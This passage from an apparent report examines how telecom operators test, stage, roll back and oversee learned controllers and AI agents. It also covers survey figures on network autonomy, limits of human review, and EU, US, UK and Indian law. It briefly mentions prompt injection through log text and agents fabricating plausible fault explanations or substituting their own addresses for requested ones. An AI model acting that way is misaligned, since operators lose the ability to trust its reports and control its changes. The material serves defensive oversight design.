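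Bilal and colleagues tested the filter in a Python simulation. It made little difference to controllers that already behaved reasonably. With a hostile controller that would otherwise starve a queue, the filter greatly reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. The filter's calculation averaged 0.04 milliseconds for 128 queues and 0.34 milliseconds for 512, about a third of each one-millisecond interval. They did not test the filter on a real switch or with Linux's packet scheduler, which may carry out instructions less exactly than the simulation did.

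Under its basic formula, the filter could also keep a queue short by discarding customers' traffic, because a dropped packet counts as removed, just like a delivered one. Bilal and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for dropping packets and let operators reserve a minimum share of capacity for important traffic. In one test without such a minimum, delay-sensitive traffic had long delays while bulk traffic looked healthy.

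### Small releases

Releasing a new controller to a few sites first limits the harm from mistakes that the tests and filters miss. The rarer a failure is, the more sites the trial needs to catch it. Suppose a new controller fails in 1% of a network's 10,000 cells. A trial in ten randomly chosen cells has a 90% chance of missing all the affected ones (0.99¹⁰). With 300 cells, the chance falls to 5%. An operator might therefore start with ten cells to catch failures that happen everywhere, then expand to 300 before releasing the controller to the rest.

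Choosing equipment for a trial at random is inefficient if failures depend on the type of equipment. If a network has thirty hardware versions, the trial should include all of them, even the rare ones. On congested links, a partial trial can give misleading results, so the operator should release the controller to whole links or areas.

Each stage must also last long enough for problems to appear. If judging a change in a radio network takes a week, three stages take three weeks. Early successes are a poor reason to skip a stage if the next one makes a different kind of change, as Rogers found in 2022.

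Staging also has to include data files and settings, since a new file for an existing model was enough to cause Cloudflare's 2025 outage.

### When rollback fails

If a new controller causes trouble, the operator can return the network to its earlier configuration. This works when the earlier configuration still exists, engineers or software can reach the equipment, and restoring the settings also restores the service.

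A bad change can cut engineers off from the equipment they need to repair. This happened at Rogers, whose management network depended on the core network that had failed. A separate management network avoids this dependency, but it costs money and needs regular testing.

A cheaper protection is a timer on the router that restores the old configuration unless the router receives confirmation of a change within, say, ten minutes. Because the timer runs on the router, it still works after a change has cut off access. At Rogers, a timer could have restored the deleted filter, although the core routers that crashed might still have needed a restart. The confirmation should depend on a test of customers' service, because engineers may still be able to log in after a change that cuts off everyone else.

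Automation can delete the configuration that engineers would restore after a failure, much as Amazon's automation deleted a plan that was still in use. Operators need to keep a known good version where the automated system cannot delete it. For a learned controller, that means saving the policy together with its input definitions and limits, because an old policy may process inputs incorrectly if their definitions have changed.

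Rolling back a change restores the settings but not the state of everything that depended on them. At AT&T, the surge of phones reconnecting delayed recovery for hours after staff reversed the change. An operator may need to reconnect customers gradually or keep spare capacity for the recovery.

Automatic rollback also needs a reliable signal that something is wrong. Belter and Głąbowski note that some O-RAN systems undo changes after detecting worse performance. This can catch a sudden failure, but a small drop in performance may take a week to confirm, and by then several other changes may have followed. Reversing only the first change could create a combination of settings that nobody has tested.

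### Separating proposals from execution

Language-model agents can take such varied actions that they need a stricter separation between proposing changes and carrying them out. In a design by Zhang and colleagues, the model can read data and draft commands, but controllers, verifiers, authorisation systems and change-management procedures outside the model control whether and how those commands are carried out.

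The separated design could be applied to the NetConfArena run in which an agent's later routing rule replaced its first one. The agent would submit its proposed configuration instead of entering commands on the router. A checker such as Batfish would calculate the new routes and compare them with the old ones. The comparison would show that traffic to the first destination had changed, and the system would reject the proposal or return it to the agent with the evidence.

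If the change passed, an authorisation system would check whether the agent may make this kind of change on this device at this time. A separate program would then apply the change with its own credentials, test the result and reverse the change if the test failed. The agent would never hold the password needed to change a router, so hostile text in a log could not make it bypass these checks.

The verifier should not get its requirements only from the agent. If the agent misunderstands a request and writes both the change and the test, the test may contain the same mistake and fail to catch it. In another NetConfArena task, an agent replaced the requested addresses with its own. Comparing the result with the original request would have caught the error, but checking for consistency would not have.

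Separation also does not protect against a false diagnosis if every check covers only the proposed change. For example, an attacker might convince an agent that a healthy link is faulty. Switching the link off may be valid, permitted and safe for routing, but it still wastes capacity. The system also needs independent evidence of the fault, such as a measurement the agent did not choose.

These checks take time, which matters more for a controller that acts every few milliseconds than for an agent that already needs minutes to diagnose a fault. They also cannot cover everything. A configuration checker can predict a change in reachability but not the effect of a new antenna angle. For antenna changes, the operator has to rely on a digital twin, a limited range of allowed angles or a small trial.

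### A wrong goal can pass every check

All these methods compare a controller's behaviour with something the operator specified, such as a property, reward or limit. If the specification is wrong, the controller can pass while doing harm. For instance, the reward in the two-link example ignores delay. ReGuard would report no regret for a controller that sent traffic by a needlessly long route, because it would score the reference methods with the same reward. A staged release would also look successful if the operator measured only link use.

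Orca can mistake the added delay of a longer path for queuing delay. A controller that made the same mistake could keep its sending rate too low and still satisfy Canopy's requirement not to enlarge the window when queuing delay is high. Training the controller to satisfy that requirement more often could make the problem worse.

Hard limits can protect outcomes the operator already knows it must not sacrifice, such as coverage for emergency calls. To find mistakes in the controller's goal, the operator needs measurements that the controller is not optimizing, such as customer complaints or service in the worst cells. Some of these must come from outside the controller's usual data. For example, the coverage score leaves out phones with no signal, so someone may have to take a phone to a street to check whether an antenna change has cut off service there.

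## How much authority operators have handed over, and what people still do

After testing a controller and limiting its commands, an operator must still decide which changes the controller may make without human approval. In late 2026, operators let software act alone mainly on narrow, repeated tasks, such as adjusting antennas around a failed site. They have automated equipment and configuration changes much less. Published figures on autonomy can give a very different impression because they measure different things.

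### Why the published figures disagree

The most direct survey is TM Forum's. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 21% of respondents in March 2026 rated their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. With 125 respondents, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance.

Other surveys covered different questions or different groups of people. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* gives the share of operators that call their network highly autonomous, while Bain and TM Forum surveyed technology chiefs about selected parts of their networks. Heavy Reading's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives results for respondents whose companies had already taken a formal assessment. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer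 service gains* covers an Nvidia survey that also included equipment makers and consultants.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TM Forum, in Fierce Network | 125 people at 80 companies | 21% at Level 3 or above overall |
| IBM | Operators | 6% have a highly autonomous network |
| Bain | Technology chiefs at leading operators | 20% at Level 4 or 5 in selected domains |
| Heavy Reading | 51 respondents with an assessment | Just under half at Level 4 or 5 in edge IP and fixed wireless |
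| GSMA Intelligence, in TelecomLead | Operators | More than two thirds no higher than Level 2 |
| Nvidia, in Computer Weekly | 1,038 people, about a quarter from operators | 88% at Levels 1 to 3 |

Most of these results are compatible. An operator can have one highly automated domain and still be at Level 2 overall, and companies that pay for an assessment are probably ahead of the rest. An Accenture study that Fierce Network also cites is harder to reconcile with the others, because it puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, whereas TM Forum places most between Levels 2 and 3.

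TM Forum also certifies individual uses. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that the number of Level 4 certificates rose within a year from 15, held by six operators, to 53, held by 20. Asia accounts for 87% of the certificates. An operator with two or three certificates may still run most of its network by hand. The same article's figure of almost 40% is the share of operators with ambitious targets and does not measure what they have achieved.

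Scores for particular tasks are more informative. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* pools results from 45 operators that have used TM Forum's assessment tool since 2024. They averaged 3.9 for energy efficiency, 2.7 for fault management, and only 1.9 for change management, which covers everything from setting up a service to upgrading equipment. Bain blames old support systems, equipment from several vendors, and data split between departments.

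These averages probably overstate the industry's progress. Operators choose which scenarios to assess and mostly score themselves, though TM Forum has validated about 40 assessments from 13 of them. The average score for assessed scenarios reached 3.7 in 2025, but Bain still places most operators at Level 1 or 2 across their whole networks.

### Level 4 at three operators

China Mobile has some of the highest validated scores. Its subsidiaries in Henan and Guangdong scored 4.0 for managing faults in their IP networks, and the company also scored 4.0 for saving energy in its radio network. It scored 3.6 for keeping its core network stable, which is below Level 4.

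**Telefónica** ended 2025 with 12 Level 4 uses across Spain, Germany and Brazil, according to TelecomLead's *Telefonica advances AI-powered networks with 12 Level 4 autonomous network use cases*. Several change the live network, such as software that finds and fixes faults in the Spanish IP network and the Brazilian 5G core. Others help with planning, such as deciding where to build fibre in Spain, and one is a virtual assistant for trouble tickets in Germany. A poor fibre plan wastes money but does not disconnect anyone within minutes, so counting all 12 overstates how much control of the network Telefónica has handed over.

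Telefónica's markets are moving at different speeds, according to *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (Le Maistre, 2026). The company aims for an average of 3.75 by 2028 and Level 4 across the three countries by 2030.

**Deutsche Telekom** does not give a TM Forum level in its announcements about RAN Guardian, the agent that prepares its mobile network for crowds. According to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*, the company has people review what its agents do but is happy to let the agents make most decisions. Tomás reported that it still requires human approval for critical changes. For other changes, the timing of the review matters, because a reviewer who sees an action afterwards can help improve the agent but cannot stop that action.

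None of these accounts lists the changes that need approval, so an outsider cannot tell whether the software in China Mobile's Level 4 fault management has more authority than RAN Guardian, which has no assigned level.

American operators describe a similar mix in Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*, from October 2026. AT&T's software analyses trouble tickets and sometimes makes the repair itself. T-Mobile's self-organising network adjusts antennas to cover the gap when a nearby site fails. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, says that handing over entire networks is still years away because people are needed to solve complex problems.

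### Who measured the savings

Operators themselves reported nearly all the published gains. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that, by reaching Level 4 in its control rooms, China Mobile cut its back-office operations staffing by more than 30% and its average repair time for faults and complaints by 30%. The report does not give the starting year or say how the company separated the effect of automation from that of newer equipment or other reorganisation.

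Deutsche Telekom's claim that it cut the time needed to manage major events by more than 95% has a similar weakness, because the baseline is unclear. Telkomsel, an Indonesian operator, reported smaller gains from a regional trial of predictive operations. According to Fierce Network, it lost 12.6% less wireless traffic and repaired faults 6% faster. Telkomsel's figures would be more convincing alongside results from a similar region that kept the old methods.

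T-Mobile has given unusually specific figures for its response to a winter storm in January 2026. It says it made about 30,000 antenna adjustments, and that its self-organising network restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours. Most customers regained service before the power came back, so restored power cannot explain the whole recovery. But backup generators and repair crews may have contributed, and T-Mobile has not estimated how many customers would have regained coverage without the adjustments.

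Some of the most impressive numbers are targets or forecasts. Bain's survey found that most operators were aiming to cut operating costs by around 30% by 2028. TM Forum reports that some operators think enough automation could resolve 95% of trouble tickets without a person. Even if it did, the work would probably fall by less than 95%, because the remaining tickets would tend to be the hard ones. If 1,000 tickets take an hour each on average, and the 50 left over take four hours each, staff still have 200 of the original 1,000 hours of work, so the saving is 80%.

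In TM Forum's *Telcos need to consider the impact of agentic AI on humans*, an adviser named Bell describes a large operator that runs many AI projects under a three-year contract and finds that none is paying for itself.

TM Forum also argues that automation could prevent outages, because human error during changes causes the "overwhelming majority" of them. But in the European incident reports for 2024, human error and faulty software changes together account for well below half of the incidents.

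### One ladder or five axes

Zhang and colleagues, who doubt that one ladder can describe these systems, use five axes instead. They grade three of them as follows.

| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | Fixed rules | Programs or optimisers with explicit goals | Learned policies | Planning that compares alternatives |
| Adaptability | Never changes by itself | People select or tune settings | Periodic updates from data | Continuous updates within authorised limits |
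| Knowledge | Raw measurements | A structured picture of the current network | Models that predict the effect of an action | Outside sources, past incidents and known limits of the models |

The fourth axis, control delegation, is the system's authority to act. The fifth, interface, is how people give the system goals and receive evidence from it.

A fixed rule that tilts an antenna whenever a neighbouring site fails scores 0 for decision logic and adaptability, but it acts on its own. An agent that compares several repairs using manuals and past incidents scores 3 for decision logic and knowledge, yet it may have no authority to act. A single grade would have to rank one above the other, but an operator assessing immediate risks mainly needs to know what each system can change.

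A higher score is not always better. Zhang and colleagues note that an optimiser, which scores 1 for decision logic, can be easier to audit than a learned policy, which scores 2. A system that keeps updating itself also needs closer monitoring, because its past results may not apply to its current version.

The practical case for a ladder is that it gives operators a common measure. Bain argues that without one, they struggled to decide where and how much to invest. The scores also gave network engineers, IT staff, customer service and suppliers a shared way to discuss automation. Dozens of companies could not easily compare themselves using five-part profiles of every system they run.

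But a common measure is useful only if different assessors would give the same network the same score. TM Forum has found its assessment tool too subjective and high-level, and is revising it. Averaging scores across domains hides further differences. Telefónica's target of 3.75 could mean three domains at Level 4 and one at Level 3, or two at Level 5, one at Level 4 and one at Level 1, which has almost no automation.

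Operators could keep the scale and publish one more line with each grade, stating what the system may change on its own, within what limits, and who can stop it. The grades would still be comparable, and the added line would give the information that matters most for safety.

### What human approval can and cannot do

A reviewer may have information the software lacks, for example that a crew is working at a site or that a hospital depends on a particular link. A reviewer can also reject a plainly unreasonable request. But careful review takes time, and automated systems can propose changes faster than people can read them.

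If a system proposed 10,000 changes a day and each took five minutes to check, reviewing them would take about 833 hours a day. That would occupy about 104 people for eight hours each, without breaks. A team of 20 working the same hours would have less than a minute per change. At five minutes each, T-Mobile's 30,000 storm adjustments would have needed 2,500 hours of review while customers waited for a signal.

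Reviewing only the risky changes would make the work manageable. If 2% of the 10,000 changes are critical, two or three people can handle the roughly 17 hours of checking. The other 9,800 go ahead without review, so safety depends on sorting the changes correctly. Rogers's risk algorithm rated the change that caused its 2022 outage as low risk.

Equipment makers favour having people approve the rules for network changes instead of each change. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Oguz Sunay of Nokia argues that people should approve policies and leave routine decisions to the software. Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung suggests limiting an agent to, for example, one network slice or restarting one function, and testing its actions in a digital twin first. Approving policies makes review manageable, but a mistake in a policy affects every decision made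 under it.

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a series of individually reasonable approvals can also end in a disaster that nobody authorised. For example, an engineer might approve ten separate requests, each to lower an antenna's power by half a decibel. Each change is minor, but together they cut the power to about a third of its original level and could leave a street without coverage. A limit on the total change would catch this even if the engineer did not.

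Human checkpoints can still stop errors from building up. In Mobile World Live's *Operators call up agentic AI* (April 2025), AT&T's data chief Andy Markus says the company puts people between agents working in sequence because each agent might be wrong a few percent of the time. If each of ten steps has an independent 3% chance of error, the sequence succeeds only 74% of the time. A person checking halfway through helps only if they notice the error, which is harder when the agent's explanation is persuasive.

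### Over-trust and lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in factories and aircraft that network operators now face. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest. People have to watch a system that rarely fails, which they do badly, and take over when it fails and the job is hardest. They also get less practice, so their skills fade. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training.

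Reviewers can come to over-trust an automated system when nearly all its changes are good. If one change in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that both experts and novices over-relied on automated aids, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. The problem was worst when people had other tasks competing for their attention, as control-room staff usually do.

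Direct evidence from networks is limited to a few incidents, such as the skipped review before AT&T's 2024 outage and the mistaken risk rating at Rogers. These cases do not show how often reviewers let a bad change through. An operator could measure this by adding known bad changes to the review queue, while blocking them from the network, and counting how many its reviewers approve.

The best comparison for lost skill comes from aviation. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand, but many had trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Network engineers may lose skills in a similar way, since it is easier to remember how to type a command than how to work out which of several recent changes broke the network. A similar test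 of network engineers would be valuable, and a digital twin would be a good place to run it.

Bainbridge suggested having staff run the system by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. For a network, practice should include failures that also take away the usual tools, because Meta and Rogers both lost theirs during their outages.

### Smaller teams and darker control rooms

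Operators are cutting staff while they automate, but it is hard to tell how many of the lost jobs involve running networks. Vodafone Germany announced in November 2026 that it would cut about 2,300 roles over two financial years, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026). It plans to have AI analyse network faults and develop solutions, but it is also merging sales with customer service and simplifying its structure. Virgin Media O2 had announced thousands of job cuts days earlier, and BT was also shrinking its workforce. Of these figures, only China Mobile's 30% cut refers specifically to operations staff.

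Bell recounts that after one company demonstrated its AI agents, employees asked the human resources department when they would get their severance packages. Telefónica says it is retraining employees as part of its automation programme. If experienced engineers leave before the new systems have handled a serious failure, a company loses the people best able to take over.

Some in the industry expect the "dark NOC", a network operations centre that runs without staff. In Agile Telco (2026), the magazine's editor George Malim writes that this is still a long way off. Many control-room systems do not integrate well with AI, few operators trust agents to run everything, and unusual problems still need people. Malim expects smaller local centres to become unstaffed first, while staff move to the higher-level centres that oversee them.

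Cutting staff as automation takes over their work could leave an operator short of people during a large outage, even if it works well on ordinary days. Suppose 100 engineers handle routine faults and automation takes over 80% of their work. Twenty people could manage the rest, but a failed core network might need all 100 at once, some of them at distant sites. Operators therefore need enough staff for the worst outage they want to be able to handle, or outside help that does not depend on the same network.

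### Should proof come before authority?

People in the industry disagree about when to give software more authority, though few argue for unlimited autonomy. One approach is to extend its authority whenever it has done well at a particular task. The other is to wait until operators can prove what an agent did, why it did it, and whether it stayed within its limits. Pearce presents this as a defining question for the industry.

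Deutsche Telekom's expansion resembles the first approach. After RAN Guardian's first months in Germany, the company began extending it to the Czech Republic and Croatia. KDDI in Japan is also moving in stages. It tested its automation software in a laboratory for six months, is starting with its fixed network, and will add the mobile network from 2028. The argument for this approach is that live use provides evidence a laboratory can't, and that waiting can leave customers worse off, as it would have left T-Mobile's during the storm.

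People who want proof before operators delegate control can cite a survey that TM Forum (2026) ran with IBM. Among 130 decision-makers, each from a different operator, 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence. The question covered AI across the business, not just in networks. TM Forum has a reason to stress this gap because it is promoting its own solution, which it describes as a governed layer in which agents operate alongside conventional systems (TM Forum, 2026). But operators' own announcements also suggest that the gap is real, since they leave out baselines and approval rules.

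Philippe Ensarguet of Orange is more sceptical of agents themselves. In TelecomTV's *Agentic AI “not even a teenager”*, from late 2025, Ensarguet warns that running agents in production is different from trialling them, and asks other operators whether they really need agents. Operators may not need an agent for a task that a fixed rule already does well.

It is much easier to prove what an agent did than why it did it. An operator can log the agent's version, its inputs, its commands and the permission it used. The agent's written reasons are weaker evidence, since agents in FaulT-Bench could give convincing explanations for faults that did not exist. Rerunning the agent with one input changed would give a better idea of what influenced it, but the operator would have to repeat the test many times because the agent's answers vary.

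The first approach also depends on records, because an operator needs them to count an agent's successes, and it requires many successes. RAN Guardian took just over 100 actions in its first month. Even if every one had been correct, which Deutsche Telekom has not said, the true error rate could still have been as high as 3%. At 10,000 changes a day, that would mean 300 mistakes.

How long an operator should require human approval therefore depends on the action. Software can reasonably be allowed to make small antenna adjustments on its own early, provided the operator logs them, measures their effect on customers and can reverse them quickly. Deleting a routing filter should require a person's approval for much longer, because one mistake could take down the whole network and the tools for repairing it.

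## Law, standards and responsibility

An operator that lets software change its network without approval still has a legal duty to provide the service. Other companies may also have contributed to a failure, and the law treats each differently.

Suppose an operator in the EU uses an agent to save energy in its mobile network. An equipment vendor sells the agent, which runs on a large language model from a third company. After the model supplier releases an update, the agent starts to misread the operator's inventory. At several hundred sites, it switches off the band that provides basic coverage along with the spare bands. The vendor had not built in a rule against this, and the operator had stopped reviewing the agent's changes. About 600,000 customers lose service for three hours, and some emergency calls fail.

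The operator must answer to the telecom regulator for an outage, whatever its cause. Whether the vendor has public duties of its own depends largely on how the EU's AI Act classifies the agent.

### Is a network controller high-risk?

The AI Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. One category of these covers critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system is in this category if it is intended as a safety component, helps manage or operate the infrastructure, and is used by a company that its government has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one operator but not at another.

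Most of the uncertainty is about the term "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret it narrowly, as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents injury or damage to property. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. Human approval does not affect whether a system falls within the listed use, so an operator could not avoid the category just by having an engineer confirm each change.

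The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that became law in July, complicates this reading. Its definition of a safety component excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. Despite that exclusion, any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is a safety component.

The energy-saving agent fits both descriptions, because its purpose is efficiency but its failure blocked emergency calls. Read literally, the amendment could make it a safety component. The Commission's draft suggests otherwise, but it dates from May, before the amendment became law. *Recital 55*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, also supports the narrow reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, which fits a fire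 alarm better than a controller that runs the network every day.

The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are hard to reconcile with each other. The draft treats an AI system that controls traffic lights as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It does not discuss a network failure that stops people from calling an ambulance, which seems at least as dangerous. The guidelines are not binding and leave the final word to the EU's Court of Justice.

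The table applies these texts to the controllers described in earlier sections, assuming that the operator is a designated critical entity.

| Controller | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion control, video quality, traffic engineering | Not high-risk | Optimises performance |
| Link adaptation | Probably not high-risk | A failure usually slows data but leaves a connection |
| Antenna tilt, cell sleep | Disputed | Optimises performance, but a failure can block emergency calls |
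| Agent that handles tickets or only diagnoses faults | Probably not high-risk | Supports staff without protecting anyone directly |
| Agent that changes core routers | Disputed | Improves operations, but a failure can cut off every call |
| Attack detector | Not high-risk | Serves cybersecurity only |

The "safety shield" for antenna tilt would not qualify on its name alone. It is meant to perform at least as well as an existing rule, not to prevent injury.

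A provider's description of its software can affect whether the software is classed as high-risk. Under the section on regulated products in the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider sets a system's intended purpose, including through its sales materials. Advertising software as a way to keep emergency calls working after a site fails therefore brings it closer to the high-risk category than advertising better coverage does. This gives providers a reason to avoid safety claims, even for software that customers rely on for safety.

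Base stations could also come under the Act as regulated products, because EU product law covers radio equipment. This route applies only if the AI system is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and an outside body must assess the product. The amendment excludes products that need this assessment only because of spectrum or interference risks that do not affect health and safety, so a learned scheduler in a base station will probably fall outside this route too.

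### What the duties are, and when they start

A high-risk classification would give the equipment vendor most of the compliance work. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that the provider, generally the company that develops a system, must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, declare that it complies and register it. The Act also requires the system to record events automatically, and those records could show which command switched off the coverage band. The operator, as the deployer, must manage its use of the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

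If the operator had built the agent itself from a general-purpose model and used it for a high-risk purpose, the operator would become the provider. It would then need information that only the model supplier has. Under the amended Act, the original provider of a repurposed AI system must share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement in the terms of use could therefore leave the operator with the provider's duties but without that help. Where a vendor builds a high-risk system on another company's model, as in the example, the two must agree in writing what information and assistance the supplier will give.

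The amendment moved the start of the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date that would apply to the energy-saving agent. The duties for regulated products, such as radio equipment, start on 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both dates are fixed, so companies should not expect more time if the technical standards are late again.

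Many controllers may never come under these duties. A high-risk system already in service on the starting date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator that installs an agent in 2026 could run it for years under this exemption. A controller retrained every week may soon behave quite differently from the one first installed, but it is unclear whether retraining counts as a change in design. The exemption could also discourage improvements if a vendor worries that adding a new safety limit would bring the whole system under the Act.

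Providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular standard. An operator could meet this duty with a training course and still have engineers who approve nearly every change the system proposes.

### Reporting an outage

The AI Act has its own incident-reporting rules, but they are unlikely to cover most network failures. They apply only to high-risk systems, and an infrastructure failure counts as a "serious incident" only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. A three-hour outage is reversible in the ordinary sense. The outage would qualify more easily if someone died because an emergency call failed, since the Act also covers deaths that an AI system causes indirectly.

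Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the general deadline for reports under the EU's AI Act as 15 days after a company becomes aware of an incident, or 10 if the incident may have caused a death. It also describes a Commission proposal to limit these reports in sectors that already have equivalent rules. Operators would then use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights, and report everything else under NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security.

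NIS2 applies to both conventional and learned software. Operators must take measures to manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and senior managers must approve and oversee those measures. After a significant incident, an operator has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. The final report must describe the likely root cause, so a thorough report on the example would mention the agent, but NIS2 does not separately require operators to say whether AI was involved.

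Other countries also mostly define reportable events by their effects.

| Country | What an operator must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outages of at least 30 minutes that affect 900,000 user-minutes, under long-standing FCC rules | 2 hours for mobile networks |
| United Kingdom | Events with a significant effect on a network or service | As soon as reasonably practicable |
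| Canada | Major outages, under interim rules from 2023 | 2 hours |
| India | Telecom security incidents | 6 hours |

In the United States, the example would total 108 million user-minutes (600,000 customers for 180 minutes), 120 times the threshold. FCC rules also require carriers to send emergency calls to the right call centre and to warn those centres about outages that affect them. The agency's best-known decision on AI, from 2024, concerns artificial voices in unwanted phone calls, not network control.

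British law defines a "security compromise" broadly enough to include an accidental loss of service, and it requires operators to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available. In 2024, Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for being badly prepared to respond when a configuration error disrupted its emergency call service in June 2023. If a learned controller had made the same error, Ofcom could have applied the same duty without examining the model. The two-hour rule that Canada's telecom regulator introduced after the Rogers outage also depends on the loss of service.

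India's reporting rules focus more on security. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), co-written by Avinash Agarwal of India's Department of Telecommunications, examines how they apply to AI failures. Telecom rules from 2024 require a report within six hours, but only for events that create a risk to "telecom cyber security". India's older computer security rules might cover a complete outage, because they include harm to the availability of a service. India's data protection law applies only if personal data is compromised.

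Agarwal and Nene conclude that India's rules leave a gap for failures that degrade service without an attack or a data breach, such as a model that becomes less accurate over several months or gives one region slower service than the rest. For complete outages, the gap is narrower than their analysis suggests, because India's telecom regulator separately requires operators to report when service fails across a whole district for more than four hours. The three-hour outage in the example would still be too short for this requirement to apply.

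The main outage rules in these countries do not require operators to state whether an automated decision was involved. A regulator could therefore receive ten accurate reports of outages involving the same model and have no simple way to connect them.

Agarwal and Nene propose mandatory reporting of high-risk AI failures in telecoms, in a standard format, to an existing government body. But they define an incident broadly, as any event in which AI directly or indirectly introduces "unpredictable outcomes" into an automated process. An antenna controller that makes thousands of adjustments a day could produce many such outcomes without affecting a single call. The regulator would need a reporting threshold, such as a minimum number of affected customers or any failed emergency call.

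Operators also have reasons not to report failures. Agarwal and Nene list fear of legal action, damage to reputation and the difficulty of finding the root cause in a complex model. Public databases of AI incidents do not make up for these missing reports, because they depend on voluntary submissions or news stories, and a failure inside a network may produce neither.

### Who pays for the example outage

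Customers would normally seek compensation from the operator, because they have a contract with it. Depending on the country and the contract, they might get a refund for the hours without service, which for most people would be small. A shop that could not take card payments may have lost far more, but many contracts exclude or limit liability for such losses.

People who were injured or whose property was damaged may also have a claim against the companies that made the software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The vendor could be liable for a defective agent, and the model supplier for a defective component. A claimant would have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and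 can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. The directive does not cover a shop's lost sales.

Causation would be the hardest part of such a claim. If someone could not call an ambulance, a court would have to consider whether another network was available and whether an earlier call would have changed the outcome. It would also have to separate the effects of the faulty update, the missing rule in the vendor's software, and the operator's decision to stop reviewing changes.

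The operator and the vendor would rely on their contract to divide the losses between them. Suppliers commonly cap their liability, often based on the fees a customer pays. If the cap is one year's fees, an operator that pays €2 million a year for the agent would bear at least €13 million of the cost of a €15 million outage, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The vendor then has too little reason to prevent rare but very expensive failures, unless it also worries about losing customers. Operators could negotiate higher caps for outages or require the vendor to enforce specific limits, such as never switching off the coverage band.

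### What the technical standards specify

Technical standards give companies a shared way to describe, connect and manage learned controllers. Most are voluntary, although a contract or a law can make them binding.

Recommendation Y.3172 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes how machine learning fits into a network, and Y.3173 describes how to grade a network's intelligence. 3GPP's TS 28.100 covers autonomy levels, and its TS 28.105 covers the life cycle of a model, including how management software requests training, tests a model, loads it into the network and monitors its performance. These functions make it easier to find and replace a bad model, but the operator still has to decide what counts as bad.

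ETSI has several groups working on automated networks, including groups on testing methods, AI security and network management without human intervention. Forbes and colleagues also describe TM Forum's documents, which define the autonomy levels, explain how to assess them and suggest ways to measure the benefits. China Mobile and China Unicom contributed much of the work on measuring benefits, so operators that have invested heavily in autonomy have helped decide how the industry judges it.

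These documents mostly cover terms, interfaces and procedures. They do not set a maximum rate at which a learned controller may cut off customers. An operator can therefore use compliance as evidence that systems will work together, but needs other evidence that they are safe.

Standards have more legal force under the AI Act. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. The others were still under development in October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which has since been updated. A vendor can therefore use a harmonised standard to show that it has suitable procedures, but not yet to show that its controller is accurate or robust.

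TelecomTV reported in November 2026 that ETSI and standards bodies from South Korea and Japan were exploring a global partnership for AI standards. Common tests would spare vendors from repeating the same work in each country, but an error in a common test could affect more countries.

### When competitors share a supplier

Mobile networks have few large equipment suppliers, and learned software could make operators more dependent on them. An operator that spends years adapting its rules and staff to one company's controller may find it expensive to switch, even if the interfaces are open. Verizon, for example, can write its own apps for Ericsson's controller, but it still depends on Ericsson for the system they run on.

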